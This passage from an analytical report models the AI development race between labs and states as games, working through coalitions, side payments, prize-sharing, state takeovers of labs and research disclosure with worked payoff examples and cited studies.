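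The three-lab example passes the same test when all three labs are in the coalition. If the labs start out separate, any two gain by merging (20 instead of 13.3). The third then gains by joining them (33.3 instead of 20), and no lab wants to leave if the other two would respond by racing. The result is much more hopeful because a lab loses nothing by joining. A merged pair keeps racing until the last rival has joined, whereas members of a climate agreement start cutting emissions while others are still outside. If A and B held back while C raced, they would get 4 each and C would get 72, so C would never join.

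In a real merger, each lab would give up something, such as trade secrets or control over its own research. Suppose each member loses 10 this way. Two labs that merge now get 10 each instead of the 13.3 they get by racing separately, so they stay apart. If all three merged, they would get 23.3 each, which is better than the separate race or the 20 a lab would get by leaving. All three would prefer the full coalition, but it won't form if two labs have to merge first.

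Making the merger take effect only when all three labs have signed would solve this. The first lab to sign would then risk nothing, and the last would have to choose between 23.3 and the original 13.3. Climate modellers have studied such ratification thresholds, along with punishments, reputation and links to other issues, as ways to enlarge agreements.

What members expect after a departure matters just as much in climate models. In one tradition, they expect any departure to end the agreement, so all countries stay. In another, they expect the rest of the coalition to remain together, and most countries leave or never join. In a third group of models, between these extremes, countries work out who else would leave or join. Grabisch and colleagues add a cost of leaving and find that it can make the stable coalition larger. In the three-lab example, where leaving can raise a lab's payoff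 from 33.3 to 72, an exit cost of 39 would keep every lab in even if the others never responded. Countries have left climate agreements, as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol and the United States did with the Paris Agreement.

Differences between countries have mixed effects on coalitions. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) applies these ideas to space debris. It builds on work in which unequal costs and benefits allow larger coalitions that achieve more. But Grabisch and colleagues describe a model in which large coalitions are stable only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good, so total emissions hardly fall.

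The number of countries that sign an AI treaty could be equally misleading as a measure of its effect. When the designers of *Intelligence Rising* added teams to early free-form games, teams that neither had advanced AI research nor governed it rarely changed the outcome much. A coalition of a hundred countries in that position might be stable and still not change the race.

### Proposals for an AI coalition

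*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest AI training runs, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence and monitor AI chips. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other powerful states could join the council later, but Scher and colleagues want changes to the agreement to require only a few parties, so that it can adapt quickly. They want membership of the coalition itself to be as wide as possible.

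They do not think two countries would be enough. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, but the halt might have to last for decades.

The three-lab example can represent this if A and B are the two leaders and C is a country that is behind. Suppose C's share of the benefits inside the coalition is 20. If C leaves and races alone, its expected payoff is 80 times its chance of winning, so C prefers to stay while that chance is below 25%. During a long halt, C could catch up enough to raise its chance above 25%, and it would then prefer to leave even if the agreement had not changed.

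Several measures in the draft would work against this. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, which would lower C's chance of winning. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and countries that refused to join could face sanctions. A sanction that lowers C's payoff by 10 would raise the cutoff from 25% to 37.5%. If these measures failed, the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects.

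Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the risks. The climate models give some reason to doubt this, because the countries in them stay out even though they fully understand the damage. But an AI disaster could be harder to ignore than one country's contribution to global warming. If C also counts a disaster as a loss of 150, it stays in the coalition without sanctions until its chance of winning reaches 62.5%. Persuading governments that the danger is real could therefore do more to hold the coalition together than a moderate sanction.

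The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025), an essay on the draft agreement, compares the agreement to a wartime alliance between rivals. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. These cases show that enemies can cooperate against a greater threat, but since they include only alliances that formed, they don't show how often rivals failed to form one. The essay acknowledges that such coalitions last only as long as the threat and that superintelligence is not an external enemy like a hostile state. This difference makes leaving more tempting, because a country that abandoned the AI coalition could try to build superintelligence itself and might hope to win the race with it.

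Other proposals would have countries develop AI together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several plans for a joint laboratory, including a Multinational AGI Consortium. A joint laboratory is closer to the full merger in the three-lab example, and it would raise the question of who controls deployment. The review also describes a proposed organization that would certify whether states meet international standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, which would put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage.

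Companies can also agree on safety while remaining rivals in everything else. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limits on how fast they develop AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, such an agreement leaves a lab's reward for speeding up unchanged. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs would respond by racing faster, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. If they also coordinated their pace, it would fall to about 4%. A modeller should therefore keep the signatories as separate players and add a shared safety rule, because merging them into one player would assume that they had also agreed to stop racing.

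## Side payments: buying restraint or support

Players who stay separate can still use *side payments* to change each other's behaviour. A side payment is a transfer that one player promises another on condition that somebody acts in a certain way. The transfer can be money, chips, research or a favourable law.

### What players bought in *Intelligence Rising*

Most of the recurring trades in the games were between governments and companies. American government teams wanted autonomous weapons, and some company teams refused to build them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in quite a few games the companies agreed in return for resources or favourable policy, and they often did the research in secret.

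Favourable regulation could also win a company's support for a national bloc. Cash was probably less tempting, because the companies' reserves grew until they could match or exceed what the government could spend on AI research. Companies close to the most advanced AI also tried to persuade governments to invest in safety, so that the companies would not have to bear the cost alone.

The Chinese government's bribes for research secrets typically went to Chinese nationals at Western AI companies, not to the companies themselves.

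None of these is a payment from one racer to another for slowing down, as a modeller might expect. The nearest case is in the game whose players published accounts, where China offered to act responsibly in return for American know-how. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call *Intelligence Rising* implicitly zero-sum, and players who see it that way have no reason to make a rival richer. The base example is not zero-sum, because the two payoffs total 60 if both players race and 100 if both hold back, which leaves 40 units to bargain over.

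To include the trades from the games, a model must treat a government and its leading company as separate players, because a single player can't trade with itself. The government can then buy restraint as well as weapons. Suppose a government loses 150 in a disaster and does not care who wins. It can pay A 23 to hold back, and A will accept, because racing is worth only 22 more to A than holding back, whatever B does. If B races, the payment lowers the risk of disaster from 0.4 to 0.2, which is worth 30 to the government. Paying B as well is worth another 30. But a government that wants A to win may refuse to pay, because if A alone holds back, A's chance of winning falls from 30% to 8%.

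Making the bribed employee a player also lets a modeller work out what the secret would sell for. If both developers race and a stolen secret raises A's share of the safe outcomes from 50% to 60%, A gains 6 and B loses 6. A would therefore pay an engineer at B up to 6 for the secret. If B knew about the offer, it would pay up to 6 to keep the engineer loyal, but the danger is the same whichever developer pays more.

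### Paying a rival to hold back

Now suppose that A and B are each bound to pay the other 25 if the other holds back.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 33, 47 |
| **A races** | 47, 33 | 30, 30 |

If B holds back, A originally got 72 by racing and 50 by holding back. A now pays B 25 either way but receives 25 only by holding back, so racing gives A 47 and holding back still gives 50. If B races, A originally got 30 by racing and 8 by holding back. B's payment raises the 8 to 33, which is more than 30. Holding back is therefore best for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Any payment above 22 has this effect, because A originally gained 22 by racing in both cases (72 − 50 and 30 − 8).

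If both players hold back, their payments cancel out. A player owes a net payment only if it races while the other holds back. That player is likely to win the race, so the payment may be hard to enforce. If the chance of collecting the 25 is only 80%, the expected payment is 20 and both players race again. A promise of 30 would make up for this, since 80% of 30 is 24.

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000), a general study of side payments published in final form in 2005, mentions that promises to pay can be enforced through reputation, a bond deposited with a third party, or the courts. Two companies in one country may be able to go to court, but rival states usually cannot. A bond would suit states better because the payer hands over the money before the race makes the payer more powerful, but whoever holds the bond must still be able to tell which player held back.

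The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* found the same problem with a promise that involved no money. They came to believe that a good ending often depends on an agreement to let other states keep their autonomy after one state has built the most advanced AI. China, for example, could promise to let Western states develop their own systems, then change its mind after winning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the agreement would need very robust technical measures inside the AI systems, along with oversight of their development. This would require rivals to cooperate on their most sensitive technology.

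### When the offers are strategic

Even perfect enforcement may not be enough, because the players also have to choose what to offer. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, both players announce binding offers at the same time and then play the game. An offer can depend on what either player does. Everyone knows the payoffs, and contracts cost nothing to write.

Jackson and Wilkie show that such players often fail to agree on the outcome with the highest total payoff, because each uses its offers to steer the game to its own advantage. In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma, two people decide whether to contribute to a public good. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4.

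If each person promised to pay the other 2 for contributing, both could contribute. But one of them can do better by promising to pay the other slightly more than 1 for every contribution either of them makes. The other person then contributes, while the one who made the offer does not and ends up with almost 3 instead of 2.

For two players, Jackson and Wilkie prove that an outcome must give each player at least as much as that player could get by being the only one to make offers. In the public goods example, each could get 3 that way, but no outcome is worth more than 4 in total.

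The base example only just meets the condition. If A alone could make offers, A's best plan would be to pay B slightly more than 22 to hold back, and then race. B would get slightly more than 30, and A would get almost 50. A already gets 50 when both hold back, so it has no reason to try this. The full version of Jackson and Wilkie's test confirms that mutual restraint can survive.

Lowering the risk from a lone racer from 20% to 10% reverses the result. A lone racer then gets 81 and the other player gets 9. A can pay B slightly more than 21 to hold back, race alone and keep almost 60. B could do the same to A, and no outcome gives both of them 60. Mutual payments of more than 31 would still make holding back the best choice for both players, but the players would not settle on these payments themselves. When racing alone is fairly safe, a developer would rather race alone and pay its rival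 to hold back than have both hold back.

A modeller therefore has to specify how players make offers as well as what they can offer. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) explains that economists Ellingsen and Paltseva added a stage in which players decide whether to sign the proposed contracts. According to *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013), players can then reach an efficient outcome in equilibrium if it gives each of them at least as much as the worst equilibrium of the original game.

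*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gets a similar result by having players make small public commitments and go on to another round only if everyone agrees. They can also promise to destroy some of their own payoff instead of giving it away.

In the version with the 10% risk, A and B could each promise, in each of 32 rounds, to give up 1 more unit if they race alone. A lone racer would then get 81 − 32 = 49, less than the 50 from mutual restraint. If either player skips a step, both stop negotiating and race, which gives them 30 each. Neither can buy the other out, because a buyout costs more than 21 units and the cap is 1 per round. Geffner and colleagues compare this to disarmament in small steps. They prove that the players can reach the best joint outcome in equilibrium, but they don't prove that the players will reach it.

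### Rewards and penalties between developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who give up speed, instead of money, to influence each other's behaviour. This early model again uses the race in which developers choose SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. Playing SAFE is slower and costs more, but if an unsafe developer wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained. Developers meet in pairs, and successful strategies spread because other developers copy them.

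If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, developers face a dilemma when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%: they would be better off if all of them were safe, but unsafe strategies spread. Han and colleagues add two kinds of developer to this population. Both always play SAFE and give up some of their own speed to influence a rival. *Punishers* slow down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. *Rewarders* speed up a rival that was safe, for example by sharing staff or knowledge.

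A penalty can work even if it hurts both sides equally. If it is strong enough to stop both developers completely, punishers have the advantage over unsafe developers throughout the dilemma range. A reward has to speed up the rival more than it slows the giver. By the model's formula, a reward that slows the giver by 1.5 and speeds up the rival by 3 gives rewarders the advantage over unsafe developers once the risk is above about 44%, instead of 78%.

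However, a safe developer who accepts help without giving any always does better than a rewarder, so rewarders remain rare. They can still help a population move from unsafe to safe development.

In the dilemma range, penalties usually reduced unsafe development more than rewards did. But when the risk was low enough that the whole group would benefit from moving fast, efficient penalties still slowed development, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues suggest using rewards when a technology's risk is unknown and penalties when the risk is clearly high.

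That advice depends on who can use the incentives. Han and colleagues note that a developer might also use a cyberattack, for example, to slow down a rival for selfish reasons, but only safe developers can interfere in their model. In *Intelligence Rising*, racing companies poached each other's researchers, and states sabotaged their rivals' research. A modeller who adds penalties to a race should let unsafe players use them too.

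### Sharing the prize

Players can also promise to share what they win. This is easier to monitor than a payment for restraint, because it depends on who won and not on how carefully anyone worked. Suppose the winner in the base example must give the loser a share S of the prize. If both players hold back or both race, nothing changes on average. If only A races, the expected transfer from A to B is 64 × S, because A wins 72% of the time and B wins 8%. Holding back becomes the best choice when the expected transfer exceeds 22, which happens when S is above about 34%.

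*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a similar promise, the *windfall clause* that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. AI companies that adopt the clause commit to donating much of any extraordinarily large profit to good causes. This makes losing less bad for companies that value those causes, even though the money does not go to them.

Bova and colleagues add the clause to Armstrong's race model and focus on the version in which all teams know each other's capabilities. In that version, the leader's safety level equals its capability lead over the second team divided by enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60%.

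Suppose the teams consider a donation 20% as bad as a disaster, which makes it worth 80% as much as keeping the money. If every team pledges to donate a share τ of the prize, effective enmity is the original enmity times (1 − τ)/(1 − 0.2τ). A pledge of about 65% reduces it from 0.5 to 0.2, and the leader then chooses full safety. The prize, part kept and part donated, is worth 0.87 to the leader, compared with an expected payoff of 0.4 without the pledge. The leader gains because it no longer has to take such a large risk to stay ahead.

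The benefit of signing is usually larger when there are more competitors, more enmity or smaller differences in capability, all of which make the race more dangerous. Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so nobody can leave the donating to others.

Bova and colleagues also conclude that the clause is credible, because firms would rarely want to leave it when they learn who is ahead. But this conclusion covers only the period before somebody wins. Afterwards the danger has passed, and the winner would do better by keeping everything. They acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but they do not model whether doing so would benefit the winner.

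More recent work has the same difficulty. Kapelko treats a windfall clause as an equal split between the leader and the follower. Let I be the cost of deploying the AI, π the probability that it is safe, D the damage if it is not, and S the follower's share. Fear of being second makes a lab deploy once its project is worth I/((1 − 2S)π), but deployment is worth the risk only if the project is worth at least (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

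If I is 1, π is 0.5 and D is 2, a winner-takes-all race leads to deployment when the project's value reaches 2, although the project is not worth the risk until its value reaches 4. If a clause gives the follower a one-third share, both thresholds are 6, so the fear of being second no longer causes premature deployment. As the share approaches one half, the rush to be first disappears. Kapelko objects that such a clause needs an enforcer, and no world government exists.

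Sharing the prize might remove much of the reason to race, if somebody could enforce it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs have two reasons to race besides impatience. Each wants to win the prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. If catastrophe at full speed has a probability of 75%, removing the contest for the prize before the other reason closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing labs and labs under a common rule. If that probability is 25%, it closes 69%. Removing the contest second closes less of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the more dangerous case and 44% in the other.

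For states, the shared benefits could include AI technology and computing resources as well as profits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* suggests that such offers could persuade countries far behind in AI to sign a treaty. It also cites work by Dennis and others in which leading states might also share benefits to expand their global market. A country with no chance of winning has no reason to race, so it would receive its share in return for supporting the treaty, for example by enforcing trade restrictions.

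## Nationalization: when a state takes over a lab

A state that cannot persuade or pay a lab to change course may try to take it over. In a large minority of *Intelligence Rising* games, states competed directly with each other, and to do so they often had to nationalize a company.

This does not mean that seizures were common, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues also count public-private partnerships as nationalization, and the company in a partnership can remain private. Full takeovers were easier in China. Partnerships were easier in the United States, where an attempted takeover had to pass extra checks representing Congress or the courts. American companies in partnerships often kept control of deployment, so a researcher coding these games should code takeovers and partnerships separately and record who controls deployment afterwards.

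The difference between the two countries partly reflects how facilitators ruled, but the moves still matter for a race model. In these games, players usually cooperated only when a government imposed cooperation through a takeover or a partnership.

### What a takeover changes

Unlike most new actions, a takeover changes who the players are. It removes the lab as a player, gives the state control of the lab's researchers and chips, and replaces the lab's payoffs with the state's.

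Suppose A and B in the base example are companies in the same country, with no foreign rival. Their government values a win by either company at 100 and a disaster at zero. If both companies race, the risk of disaster is 0.4, so the government's expected payoff is 60. If the government takes over both companies and makes them hold back, its payoff is 100.

An attempt lowers the government's payoff by 25 whether or not it succeeds. With a probability of success s, the attempt is worth 100s + 60(1 − s) − 25, which is more than 60 only if s exceeds 0.625. A government that needs one approval, with a 70% chance of getting it, would therefore try, but one that needs two such approvals has only a 49% chance and would leave the labs alone.

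Paying both labs to hold back would not make sense for this government. Each lab wants at least 22, for a total of at least 44, but the government gains only 40 from their restraint. Taking over only A for 25 would not make sense either, because B would still race and the government would gain just 20.

Adding a foreign lab, F, changes the result. If A, B and F all race, the risk of disaster is 0.6, as in the earlier race between three labs. One of the two domestic labs wins in two-thirds of the remaining cases, so the government gets 0.4 × 2/3 × 100 = 26.7. After a takeover, a single national lab faces F, as in the base example. F races, so the government gets 8 by holding back and 30 by racing. It therefore races, and gains only 3.3 from the takeover. Even if the takeover led both countries to agree to hold back, the government would get 50, a gain of 23.3, which is still slightly less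 than the cost.

So far, the government, like the company, wants to win. Suppose it also counts a disaster as a loss of 150. The race between three labs is then worth 26.7 − 90 = −63.3 to the government. A national lab that holds back while F races is worth 8 − 30 = −22, which is better than the −30 from racing. The takeover gains the government 41.3, so it is worth attempting if s is above about 0.6. A takeover makes this race safer only if the new owner counts a disaster as a larger loss than the old one did.

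No published AI race model appears to include a state takeover of a lab as a move. The players in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) are companies, which advance by 1 in a round if they develop safely and by 1.5 if they do not. Unsafe development raises the risk of a setback for the winner, but the model has no government that could step in. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players are nations, so each lab and its state are already a single player. The choice of players affects which remedies make sense. *Strategic Preemption* proposes making the players liable for unsafe deployment, but a government could impose liability on a company much more easily than anyone could impose it on a government.

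The closest formal work is on state-owned firms. *Regulating Innovative Activity* (Delbono and Denicolò, 1991) studies a research race in which the winner takes everything. Two private firms spend too much because they duplicate each other's efforts. If one is state-owned, both spend less. The innovation then arrives later on average, but society is better off.

Because the private firm slows down too, a government might need to own only one of two labs. This would fail in the base example, because B races whatever A does. Economists have also found patent races in which the public firm spends more on research than is good for society. The public firms in this theory are public from the start, so the theory does not cover when a government would take over a private firm, or how that firm would behave if it expected the takeover.

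### Labs that expect a takeover

Some people in the industry expect a state takeover. According to Fortune (2026), Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, had spent six months telling other technology leaders that "we're going to be nationalized". This is evidence that the idea is circulating, but not that any lab has changed its plans because of it.

An oil company that expects to lose its fields to the state has a reason to pump faster and less reason to look for new ones. A lab could likewise hurry to finish its AI, or stop building data centres that the state would soon own. Which effect is stronger depends on what triggers the takeover.

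In the more dangerous version of the base example, mutual restraint is worth 50 to each lab and racing alone is worth 45. Suppose slow development gives the government time to take over both labs, which it does with probability q and without compensating the owners. A lab that races finishes before the government can act. Mutual restraint is now worth 50 × (1 − q) to each lab, which is less than 45 once q exceeds 10%. Above that threshold, racing is each lab's best choice whatever the other does, so the prospect of a takeover starts a race even if the government wanted to make development safer.

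Compensation can prevent this. If q is 50%, each lab needs to expect at least 40 for its seized business, since half of 50 plus half of 40 is 45.

The effect is the opposite if the government in the original base example takes over only a winner that raced, again with probability q and without payment. When q is above about 31%, a lone racer's payoff falls from 72 to below the 50 it would get by also holding back, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Above about 73%, restraint is the better choice even against a lab that races. This rule would be hard to enforce, because the government would have to seize a company just after it had built the most powerful AI in the world.

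The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from 2026, suggests four developments that could push Washington towards greater control:

- a model with dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or biology;
- a major training run or advance that regulators learn about too late;
- military dependence on the labs' models;
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

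A lab can avoid building a dangerous model by slowing down, but all it can do about a Chinese breakthrough is try to finish first. The essay adds that a state is especially likely to intervene if a developer admits that its model is unsafe to release, which gives developers a reason not to admit it. A modeller who includes takeovers has to specify what triggers them, because a single fixed probability would hide these differences.

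### Control without ownership

Governments can also take over some of a lab's decisions and leave the rest to the lab. The Cairo Review treats nationalization as a continuum that includes access to a model, custody of it and authority over its release. It expects the United States to begin with reporting and testing, then to require permission for some training runs and deployments, and then to draw labs into classified work, with priority access to chips and power. Outright seizure would come only if these measures failed or there was a crisis.

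Parts of this have already happened. In 2026, an executive order set up a voluntary channel for labs to give the government 30 days of access to models before release. The government also temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after concerns that users could bypass its safeguards. Anthropic remained private but lost some control over deployment, which American companies in *Intelligence Rising* often kept. A modeller can represent such cases by splitting "race or hold back" into two choices, how fast to develop and whether to deploy, and assigning each to whoever controls it.

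China's government has more power over companies, but this does not make a takeover more likely. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can steer labs through licences, procurement and the allocation of computing power, and that seizing them could drive away the researchers it needs. In the first takeover example, suppose steering already gives the government 90 out of a possible 100. A takeover would then add at most 10, so it would not be worth 25 even if it were certain to succeed. Takeovers may be easier in China, as they are in the games, but the games may still be a poor guide to how often they would happen there.

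*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes three ways the US government could create a national project: nationalizing developers, building its own project or forming a partnership. For any of these to succeed, the government would probably have to absorb friendly projects and block hostile ones, which would reduce the number of players.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes doing this gradually through a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. In the last phase, the remaining private developers would join, reducing perhaps four leading projects to one. The partnership would not ban private training runs, but it would have priority access to the most advanced chips. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a government with a monopoly on the necessary computing power could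 in effect prevent large training runs outside its own project without nationalizing any companies. In a race model, those companies would remain players with almost no chance of winning.

### When the state owns part of a lab

Some recent American proposals concern ownership more than control. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". According to Traders Union's *U.S. AI stake proposal gains cross-party backing as labs approach flotations*, Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a one-off tax that would give the government 50% of the stock in major labs, with voting rights on their boards.

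Voting rights matter more than the size of the stake. In August 2025, the government acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants. *Wind of change*, a blog post, describes the stake as passive, without votes or board seats. A similar stake in a lab would reduce all its payoffs by a tenth. If B held back, A would get 64.8 by racing and 45 by holding back, so A would still race. A 50% stake would not change A's choice either, unless the government used its votes.

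But even a passive stake can change what the government wants. In the example with two domestic labs, suppose the government can regulate only A. If B races, making A hold back raises the government's payoff from 60 to 80. If the act of regulating lowers its payoff by 10, the government still gains 10, so it regulates. If the government also receives half of A's winnings, it gets 60 + 15 = 75 when A races and 80 + 4 = 84 when A holds back. The benefit of regulating falls from 20 to 9, which is less than the 10 it would lose by regulating, so the government leaves A alone.

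Senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a political form of this conflict in three exercises that RAND Europe ran on AI-enabled cyberattacks (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model, for large-scale attacks, and the state had publicly backed and funded its developer.

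Acting against the developer, a strategic asset, meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting political and economic damage. The officials also had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to demand more information. That spending can help a state learn about a danger, but it can also make acting on the danger more painful.

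In the second turn, a competitor appeared with similar abilities and few safeguards. Its developer had published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, so the officials lost the leverage they had had over FlowGPT. Controlling the national champion did little against a model they did not control, much as taking over A and B achieved little once F was in the race.

The dilemma over the developer was among the issues that dominated all three sessions, but it was also part of the scenario. No group faced the same attacks with a developer the state had not supported. The exercises therefore show that officials recognize a downside to acting against a developer their state has supported, but not how large it is or how often it would stop them from acting. A modeller can subtract a penalty from the state's payoff whenever the state acts against its own lab, then check how large the penalty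 must be to change the state's choice.

### The case for and against

Supporters of nationalization mainly want to replace the companies' payoffs. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that people who feared unrestrained corporate development founded both companies, but market incentives then captured the companies. They think public models could serve democratic values instead of profit. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, which a few rich owners should not control.

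These arguments depend on what the government would do with the labs. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that once the state owns stakes in companies, the only fight left is over who uses that power and for what. The government's payoffs in a race model could therefore change after an election. Participants in a forecasting workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control a government-led project if it was the first to reach the level of advanced AI the workshop considered. A defence agency might care even more than a company does about beating a foreign rival.

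Opponents also expect state control to slow innovation, and the allied partnership's own proposal concedes that the partnership would be more bureaucratic than the market. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects that people have demanded central control of every major new technology. That is a reason to be suspicious of such demands, but a weaker one if AI poses a danger that earlier technologies did not.

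Slower work could help if there were no foreign rival. With F in the race, the government needs its national lab to win at least 44% of the disaster-free cases to match the 26.7 it expected from two private labs. If researchers left and that share fell from 50% to 40%, the government would expect only 24, even before paying for the takeover. A government that mainly fears disaster might still accept the loss.

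A takeover would also raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and the constitution that, according to The Cairo Review, would be hard to settle quickly. The forecasters in the workshop put the chance of the government compelling a company to build the system at only 3%. Their central forecast for a government-led project was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. For the United States, a modeller would do better to start with partnerships and treat seizure as a rarer move.

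Congress may still want the option of nationalizing a lab. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require developers of large AI systems to take part in government testing. It would also have officials prepare oversight options, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

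A lab could also approach the government, as one does in the scenario Predd and colleagues used. When the fictional American lab asked for support, participants first had to judge whether it had reached AGI, as it claimed. They wanted a framework for dealing with such companies before the technology became more powerful. A model should therefore let a lab propose a partnership and leave the government unsure how advanced the lab is.

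According to the Cairo Review essay, the greatest danger is that Washington and Beijing each interpret the other's growing control over labs as militarization. In the more dangerous version of the base example, two countries get 50 each if both hold back. If one nationalizes its labs for safety but the other thinks the first is about to race, the second country's best response is to race too, and both could end up with 15. The essay therefore recommends that the two governments agree on advance notice of risky releases, incident reporting and crisis communication before either decides that taking over its labs is the only safe choice.

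## Public disclosure and secret research

Advance notice and incident reports are ways for one government to tell another what its labs are doing. Players in a race can also reveal such things uninvited, or hide them. At least four different moves can count as disclosure:

- A developer publishes its research, and rivals can copy the method.
- A developer announces that it is ahead, which changes what rivals believe but gives them nothing to copy.
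- A player exposes a rival's secret project or broken promise, usually so that somebody else will act on it.
- An insider warns the public about their own employer.

A modeller has to represent each kind of disclosure differently. Publishing research changes rivals' chances of winning as well as what they know, while an announcement changes only beliefs. Exposing a rival matters only if the model includes an audience that can respond. An insider has to be added as a separate actor, because an employee can make a choice that the employer would forbid.

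Developers can have good reasons to reveal something to a competitor. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) mentions several from earlier economic work, such as showing strength, scaring off risk-averse competitors and preventing a rival from patenting the same idea. In its own model, firms unsure of their chances of success can keep an intermediate result secret. Useful knowledge can then reach a rival only if one of the firms gets that result soon after the race begins.

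### Openness and secrecy in *Intelligence Rising*

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a race between the technology companies almost always developed when all research was public. They give no separate figure for games with secret research, and companies generally raced in these games, so the finding does not show that openness caused the races.

The base example suggests that publishing could stop a race. A lone racer wins 90% of the time when there is no disaster. If rivals could copy everything it did, that chance would fall, and below 62.5% holding back would be the better choice whatever the other player did. At 60%, for example, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 = 48, less than the 50 from mutual restraint, and holding back against a racer is worth 32, more than the 30 from a mutual race. Public research in the games evidently did not have this effect. Perhaps it brought teams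 level without removing the advantage of finishing first, or perhaps the players did not reason this way.

Publication could also help several teams finish at once. More than one team often built radically transformative AI on the final turn, for example after someone published a basic breakthrough. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to make the game end badly. If three teams each had an 80% chance of building a safe system, all three would be safe only 51% of the time. In most race models, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so they leave out this danger.

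Being open could also provoke an attack. In quite a few games, the second-place bloc learned about the leader's project from public research or by spying, then attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Secrecy offered some protection, but stealing research was one of the players' most common actions. Teams that had worked carefully all game were often surprised near the end to find that a rival had taken their results. A modeller should therefore give a secret project some probability of discovery instead of treating it as simply visible or hidden.

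In most games, teams also used underhanded tactics in private while publicly criticizing other teams for unethical behaviour. One of the facilitators' examples is the treaty that Microsoft signed and then secretly broke, although they do not count how often teams did this. A public accusation was therefore weak evidence that the accuser was behaving well. Players could have arranged audits of companies, but they rarely made this a priority.

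Some safety research stayed secret as well, because publishing it could reveal how to make AI more capable. Teams could therefore reach the end of a game with very different knowledge of how to make their systems safe. A model with one "openness" setting could not represent this difference. A better model would let a developer decide separately whether to publish safety work and capability work, and would include some chance that published safety work helps rivals go faster.

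None of the recurring moves involves an insider warning the public. The format may explain this, because nobody plays an engineer who disagrees with the company's plans. Even when an employee sells research secrets, a foreign government initiates the sale by offering a bribe.

### Knowing how capable a rival is

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information concerns each team's capability, which is fixed before the race. They compare three cases. Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

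| Importance of capability, μ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Teams that know nothing are the safest, because each has an even chance of already being ahead, in which case cutting corners would only add danger.

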